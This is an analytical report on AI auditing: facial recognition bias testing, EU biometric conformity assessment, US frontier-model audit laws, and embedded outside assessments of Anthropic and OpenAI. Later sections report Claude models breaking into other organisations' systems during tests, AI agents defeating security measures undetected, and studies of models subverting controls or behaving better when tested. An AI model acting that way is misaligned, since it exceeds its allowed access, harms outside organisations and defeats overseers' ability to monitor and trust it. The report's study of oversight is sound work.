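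The government's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. When the person was not in it, the software wrongly suggested somebody far more often for some ethnic groups than for others. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. NPL ran the searches on a test dataset belonging to the Metropolitan Police, so the rates on the much larger national database may differ.

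Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces knew the system was biased and successfully lobbied to keep using it. They had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A better test would not have solved this problem, because the police already had a measurement of the bias and still chose the version that produced more leads.

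The Home Office's main defence is that the software does not make the decisions. A trained operator checks every suggested match, and an investigator then looks for other evidence. These steps probably prevent many errors, since the investigator may know, for example, that a suspect was in prison on the day of the crime. But visual checking is a weak safeguard by itself. Grother notes that people compare unfamiliar faces much less accurately than good software does, especially when tired, untrained or short of time. American police have arrested innocent people after false matches, including Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

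Publication did bring consequences. Emily Keaney, a deputy at Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that the regulator had not been told earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, written by Preston, Lowe and colleagues for the elected officials who oversee police forces, said it seemed clear that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this algorithm too, and the government says police can run it at settings with no significant variation between groups. The government also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces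 use the technology.

That inspection could reveal things that NPL's tests of the Cognitec and Idemia software could not. Both tests were what the biometric standards call "technology evaluations", in which a laboratory runs an algorithm on stored photographs. NPL used pictures collected in 2022 for the NEC study. It could vary the threshold, but it did not watch operators at work or trace what happened to people the software wrongly suggested as matches. An audit of police use would have to do both, and also check which settings forces chose and why.

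Shops have the same gap between testing and use. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The regulator said the system had generated thousands of false matches and that the company had deployed it without reasonable safeguards. A careful buyer could have learned from NIST's public results that algorithms differ, but those results did not measure how well Rite Aid's own cameras and watchlist photographs worked.

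### When the EU requires an outside assessment

The EU's AI Act makes biometrics the main exception to self-assessment. Providers of most systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, check their own compliance, but biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, an outside certifier. According to the Act's recitals, it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience lay in product safety and the listed systems posed different risks. The Commission had made largely the same argument in 2021.

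The biometric category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, or infer their emotions. It excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone's face lock. Article 43, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the conformity assessment procedure for each case.

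| Situation | Who assesses the system |
|---|---|
| Another listed use, such as hiring | The provider |
| Biometrics, and the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, and no such standards or specifications exist | A notified body |
| Biometrics, and the provider has applied the standards only in part or not at all | A notified body |
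| Biometrics, and the EU has accepted a standard only with restrictions | A notified body, for the restricted part |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and officially recognised. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Common specifications are substitutes that the Commission can write itself. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

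A provider that needs a notified body submits its quality management procedures and technical documents. The notified body checks both and can demand more evidence, run its own tests and examine the training and test data. If other ways of checking have failed, it can also ask for access to the trained model. It then issues a certificate that lasts up to four years. The notified body also makes periodic visits and must approve changes that could affect compliance.

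BSA wants standards to exist before lawmakers require outside audits, but the AI Act reverses that order. A biometric provider needs an outside assessor when there are no standards, and may assess itself when there are. This makes some sense because a company can check itself against a detailed standard fairly easily, whereas applying a law's general wording takes more judgement, and a company judging its own product has an obvious interest in the result. The weakness is that the notified body has no detailed standard to apply either.

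Late standards have therefore made outside assessment more likely for biometrics. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first European standard written to support the Act, but the standard covers quality management, not the accuracy of face matching. A provider that sought approval in late 2026 would probably have needed a notified body. Few providers have had to hurry, since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in July.

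Certification would also give vendors' recommendations more weight. Amazon could only advise police to use a 99% threshold, but the AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions set a minimum threshold, a European police force that went below it to get more suspects would be breaking the law. Someone would still have to check which threshold the police were using, because the certificate is issued before the system is sold.

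### How many notified bodies there are

The number of notified bodies designated for biometrics by late 2026 is uncertain and may well be zero. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported that the testing company Dekra had announced it was the first organisation authorised to assess biometric systems under the Act. Dekra had received accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council, but to become a notified body, a company also needs a member state to designate it and notify the Commission, which lists such bodies in a public register.

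Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in 2026 that designation under the AI Act could not begin until the EU and its member states had adopted further legal measures, possibly in early 2027. Its members want these procedures to move faster, and it wrote mainly about their sector. But if it is right, the missing measures would also delay designation for biometrics.

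Dekra had satisfied an accreditation council, so this delay does not show that nobody can do the work. Britain's standards body also launched its own assurance scheme for high-risk biometrics in October 2026, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). Governments were slow to set up the authorities that handle designation. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national preparations, found most member states behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Team-NB complained that legislators had left almost two years "largely unused".

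## Frontier models: how audit duties were dropped, delayed and enacted

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to enact a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. Later bills in California and New York included audit clauses that legislators removed before the final votes. Opponents of AI bills often argued in these years that auditing was not ready, but it is hard to show that this argument decided what happened to any of the frontier clauses.

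### The clause in SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, assess its risks, and put reasonable safeguards in place before release. From 1 January 2026, according to the bill summary on the legislative database LegiPlex, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer would have had to keep the full report while the model was publicly available and for five years afterwards, and show it to the Attorney General on request.

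An auditor could have confirmed that a safety protocol existed and watched a test of the shutdown procedure. Lofgren's objection about missing tests applied to the harder task of judging whether the safeguards were reasonable.

Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2024, about 15 months before the audit duty would have begun. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* says he cited concerns over "premature regulation", which is only loosely true. The veto message, quoted at length in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), mainly objects that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risks. Newsom thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

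Newsom wrote that methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", and he wanted a solution based on an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Both points express doubt about how well anyone understood the danger. He did not argue that auditors were scarce or lacked standards, and a bill that covered models according to their risks would have met his main objection even with no more auditors.

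### SB 53 and the 2030 start

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended using third-party assessments. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much narrower than SB 1047. It required large developers to publish a safety protocol and explain how they managed catastrophic risks, but did not set standards for the protocol.

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the yearly audits that were to start in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol. According to the committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813, auditors would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General.

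Auditing a company against its own promises avoids much of the problem of missing methods. Suppose a developer commits in its protocol to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and to have a named executive approve the release. The auditor can ask for the test results, compare their date with the release date and interview the executive. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. But if the protocol is vague, the auditor has little to check.

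Legislators removed the audit clause from SB 53 before the final vote. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists this first among the changes made "[t]o address opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let developers keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

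The analysis does not describe the opponents' concerns about audits. The readiness of auditing was probably one of them, since the California Chamber of Commerce wanted changes to SB 53 and had told legislators in August that delaying AB 1018's audits for years solved nothing. But immature auditing cannot explain the lower penalty or the higher revenue threshold. Companies that simply wanted a lighter law would have welcomed every item on the list.

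Only a duty of disclosure remained. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and, when they release a model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. Newsom signed this version, and it took effect in 2026.

Other California bills also lost audit clauses as they moved through the legislature, including SB 243 on companion chatbots and SB 503 on biased health-care software. By July 2026, the committee could find no enacted California law that required independent audits of AI systems. It quoted the trade groups' complaint about missing standards and auditors, and inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit and by what rules. The committee took the opponents' explanation at face value, but its inference fits the legislature's next step, which was to write rules for auditors before requiring anyone to hire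 them.

### New York drops its clause and Illinois enacts one

An early version of New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, would have required a yearly independent audit, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill in June 2025. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) compare the three states' laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* and find that only Illinois requires an audit.

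Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), on 6 July 2026. Its audit duty covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these thresholds, whichever is later.

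The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The act mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must state in the framework at what level of capability it would consider a model dangerous and what it would do then. The developer, not the state, chooses that level, so the auditor is again largely checking a company against its own promises.

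Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. In their report, they must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each important deviation and recommend improvements. They must also describe their method, name the people who did the audit and disclose those people's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

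A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Those maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the duty covers.

Illinois deals with readiness partly by giving auditors and developers almost 18 months to prepare before the start date. The act also requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". When Pritzker signed the act, no generally accepted standard for auditing a frontier developer existed. Levi and colleagues mention no licence or register for auditors, so the developer is apparently the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

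OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. The main opposition that Levi and colleagues describe came from the Trump administration, which objected to any state law regulating AI developers, an objection that having more auditors would not have resolved.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, would impose a duty sooner than Illinois does. Every covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. Unlike the Illinois auditor, the evaluator would judge the risk itself. Anthropic also wanted the government to publish standards for evaluators, consider licensing them and arrange funding that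 did not depend on any one developer. Anthropic thus accepted that the field still needed building, but did not think this justified postponing the duty for years.

### An exception for missing evaluators

The European Union addressed a possible shortage of qualified evaluators with an exemption rather than a delay. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

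With this exception, nobody has to predict when the field will be ready. If evaluators exist for one kind of risk but not another, the commitment applies only to the first. The weakness is that the developer controls much of the search. A company that offers a low fee, little time or a restrictive contract may find no qualified evaluator willing to do the work. The Code also calls only for evaluations, not for an auditor's opinion on whether the company has kept its promises.

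### California writes the rules for auditors first

SB 813 changed greatly before it became law. The 2025 version would have given companies some protection from lawsuits if a state-designated private body certified their AI. By June 2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write minimum standards and stricter "advanced safety" standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge audit methods for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

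Legislators then dropped the commission. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must consider existing standards, including international ones, and align its criteria with those of the auditing profession where practicable. A designated organisation may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. The agency must also write procedures under which it can suspend or remove organisations for misconduct.

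The final law keeps audits voluntary. It also keeps the provision on lawsuits that BSA had criticised, but adds that an audit doesn't settle the case. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 37 to 0.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The 2025 version would have started in 2027. The later start gives auditors and officials more time, but legislators loosened the independence rules by dropping the year-long bans on working for a client. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, and from taking on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An auditor could therefore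 join the client soon after signing a favourable report, as long as the two had not discussed it beforehand.

The law creating the register exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements, which addresses the Board of Accountancy's worry about inconsistent rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the board investigates.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA still opposed both bills when Newsom signed them on 9 September 2026, again arguing that national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI, a BSA member, supported both bills and called for mandatory national safety requirements, so BSA's prematurity argument no longer represented the view of all its members.

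Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and to set up the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The order cited attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had defeated security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It did not claim that more auditors had become available.

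The order also asked the agency whether it would be feasible to place verification organisations inside frontier developers' offices. The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, which would go well beyond Illinois's yearly audit. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

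If Becerra keeps to that timetable, legislators will start debating compulsory verification about four months before the state has to say who is qualified to do it. BSA could fairly object to a duty that took effect immediately. Legislators could respond by passing the duty in 2027 but delaying its start until the agency has designated the first organisations.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the dilemma behind these choices. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report says California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. It also treats SB 53's disclosures as a way to gather evidence for later rules, which a state can do while auditing develops.

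### The White House accord

In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license verification organisations, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The organisation would judge both whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The draft combines mandatory audits with public supervision close to the kind BSA admires in financial auditing.

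The White House chose a voluntary agreement, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Its four layers are internal controls, monitoring by the company, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the signatories considered it "morally binding" and that federal legislation might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms more critically as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

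The accord initially left the timing open. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the criteria for judging those controls.

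Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its safety controls, or limit the audit to a few minor risks, and still appear to have kept its promise. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. But the gap is real, and BSA has warned about it since 2023. Unlike BSA, Desai wants the signatories to set minimum qualifications and go ahead with the audits.

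### How much time each measure allows

The preparation times in the table run from the date each measure was signed or published to the date its main duty begins. For SB 1047, they run from the governor's veto, and for SB 53, from the governor's signature.

| Measure | Legal status | What has to happen | Starting date | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed | Yearly audit of compliance with the bill | January 2026 | 15 months |
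| SB 53, California, July 2025 version | Audit clause removed | Yearly audit against the developer's own protocol | 2030 | More than 4 years |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluation, unless no qualified evaluator can be found | August 2025 | Less than a month |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | Not law | Outside review of the developer's risk report | Six months after enactment | 6 months |
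| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted | Yearly audit of compliance and internal controls | January 2028 | 18 months |
| SB 813, California | Enacted | State publishes criteria for verifiers; no audit duty | May 2027, originally January 2028 | 8 months, originally 16 |
| AB 1405, California | Enacted | State opens a register of auditors; no audit duty | December 2027, originally January 2029 | 15 months, originally 28 |
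| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | 3 months |

The duties are too different to conclude from their preparation times, more than four years for SB 53 and three months for the accord, that auditing matured very quickly after 2025. A company can satisfy the accord's first deadline by signing a contract, while a developer in Illinois will need a finished report by someone with relevant expertise. The Code can start almost at once because it excuses developers who can't find an evaluator. Legislators may set a short preparation time because they think auditors are ready, or because they are asking little of them.

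The number of auditors also matters less here than in hiring. AB 1018 could have sent many businesses looking for auditors at once, but only a handful of companies train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year, so a few good audit firms could serve all of them. It is harder to find auditors who understand these models and can risk displeasing a developer, because losing one of about six clients means losing a large part of the available business.

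SB 1047's start date for audits was the most questionable on grounds of readiness. Its audits would have begun in January 2026, a month after Brundage and colleagues judged that full frontier auditing did not yet exist. That is a good argument that the audit opinion on reasonable safeguards was premature, but it was not the reason the governor gave for the veto.

Illinois's date is easier to defend, because its auditors mainly have to compare what a developer did with what it said it would do. Brundage and colleagues already considered limited audits possible in 2025. California's accelerated schedule may also help. The state's original deadline for publishing its criteria for verifiers was the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and its deadline for opening its register was a year later. Both should now be available before the Illinois duty begins, and an Illinois developer could use them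 to choose an auditor, although Illinois law does not require it.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems early. Their law firm, Skadden, advises companies on compliance, so it has an interest in encouraging early preparation. But each trial would also give an audit firm some practice before the duty begins.

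## Frontier models: what outside assessors can establish

An "audit" can mean checking that a company followed its safety policy, measuring what a model can do, or judging whether the model is safe. Illinois will mainly have auditors check whether a frontier developer kept its own promises. People who say that audit methods for frontier models are not ready are usually thinking of harder questions, such as whether a model might help someone build a weapon or work against the company that runs it. The best evidence of how well outsiders can do each task dates from 2026, and much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them.

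### What each task needs

The developer in the earlier example, which promises to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, might also have a policy that bars the release of any model that scores above 60%.

To check compliance, an auditor mainly needs dated records and access to the staff involved. Two competent auditors with the same records should usually agree on whether, for example, a model scored 52% a week before its release. This work is close to ordinary financial auditing and has the same main danger, that the company has left something out of the records.

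To measure what a model can do, assessors need access to it, preferably including a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. They also need computing power, a test that resembles the real task, and people who know how to get the best performance out of a model. If the model scores 40%, they can say that it can do at least that well, but not that 40% is its limit, because a better attempt might score higher.

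To judge whether a model is safe, assessors need all of this. They also have to estimate how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, assess whether the safeguards would stop misbehaviour, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Passing tests provides only limited evidence. A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of cases would still pass all of 1,000 realistic trials about one time in 20, so a perfect result cannot rule out a rate of about that size at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the model would fail about 3,000 times if the company's staff gave it a million tasks. Even this calculation assumes that the trials resemble real work and that the model doesn't behave better when tested.

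Checks of company records have already found errors. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its models could automate research and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The mistake was small, but anyone with the survey could confirm it.

A more serious case concerned Anthropic's Claude models, which had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it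 might not have done so if it hadn't had to prepare records for an outsider.

Compliance checks can still fail for lack of access. As part of METR's work at Anthropic that autumn, METR and the company planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Such a check needs usage records and a rule for sorting projects into the two groups, so immature science probably wasn't why it failed.

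### METR's October review

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). It reasoned that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour was very unlikely. It also expected monitoring and other safeguards to catch many of the remaining problems. The company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

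In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that the rating was probably right but that Anthropic had not shown it to be right. Their best guess was that the risk from the company's models as of July was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training models to behave well. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

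These two answers are compatible. A model that cannot carry out a long, concealed plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. But this inability is not evidence that its aims are good, and it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. To rule out misalignment, Anthropic would need methods that would have given a different result if the model had been misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw some examples left out of the public version, which made the company's monitoring seem weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

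Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. They could find weak reasoning in the report, but they could not check its accuracy against Anthropic's systems.

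METR's May review had reached a similarly mixed conclusion. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its own tests and the public record since the model's release persuaded it. The survey that Anthropic cited had too few respondents and too coarse questions to establish much.

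Anthropic's August report acknowledges that its argument could fail, for example if hidden abilities are stronger than Anthropic believed or if dangerous behaviour appears suddenly as models grow. The disagreement is therefore about how much the available evidence supports, and there is no agreed audit criterion for how much is enough. An auditor who had to answer "safe" or "not safe" would have had trouble expressing METR's view.

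### METR's November assessment

METR next asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. Rapid acceleration would matter for safety because each model could help build the next before outsiders had examined it.

METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on training, staffing and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. They neither asked for nor received access to try those models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

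Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The central measurement, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytic choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

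The measurement was usable but had wide limits, and readers could not check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing research down. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

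Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a leading developer sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which many people worried about AI risk would not want. But the company also has a commercial interest in keeping this information secret, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. METR could at least disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions.

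The assessment also shows what outsiders can learn from confidential documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible but more reassuring than the evidence behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

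### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors had much less access a few years earlier. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. These tests were usually short, confidentiality agreements limited what testers could publish, and METR considered its early access insufficient for a proper evaluation. In 2024, METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o after the text version was in public use. People at METR thought companies' reluctance to share access and information held back such work more than limits on METR's own capacity or expertise did.

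Access then widened in steps. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, that outside testers received early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model in 2025. METR read unredacted drafts, put written questions to Anthropic and interviewed its staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might escape human control. Apart from exceptions marked in that report, none of the redactions were important to METR's conclusions, so redactions as heavy as November's are not inevitable.

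In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving METR staff what it called "employee-like access". The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment so they could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

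OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each assessor has an agreed scope, such as alignment, safeguards or monitoring. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

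Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine selected internal tests, many transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the raw reasoning that the models write before answering. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, but the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

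Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They want to find out whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would notice.

| Arrangement | What the assessors can examine | Who controls publication |
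|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Early versions and release candidates | OpenAI reported findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant" |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, benchmark scores and interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | METR controlled its conclusions; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
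| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo publishes and can explain its limits; OpenAI can redact |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Transluce publishes after redactions, but nothing on internal-only models |

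Money creates less of a conflict here than in New York, where employers choose and pay their auditors. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free use of Claude, and Transluce accepts only computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. METR can afford this because donors support it; in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Few auditors under a general mandate could work without charging fees.

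Assessors still depend on the companies for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR could not be a meaningful check because it was too small, its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has disclosed the social ties, and also that one member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

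METR's conduct answers part of the criticism. It published a harsh assessment of Anthropic's reasoning in October and questioned one of the company's public figures in November. But METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, so it or a less secure assessor might be less frank next time.

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, that it had offered too little. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the program fell short of Altman's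 promise. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a finding as a result. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

### Grading how much an audit proves

When access varies this much, readers learn very little from the word "audited". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants every audit to carry a grade. Its four grades, called AI Assurance Levels, come from the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues.

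At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. They see some confidential information but take much of what the company tells them on trust. They can say that the company's claims appear to hold, provided its information is honest and reasonably complete. At the second level, auditors examine the company as a whole. They need more documents and more contact with staff to compare what managers say with other evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

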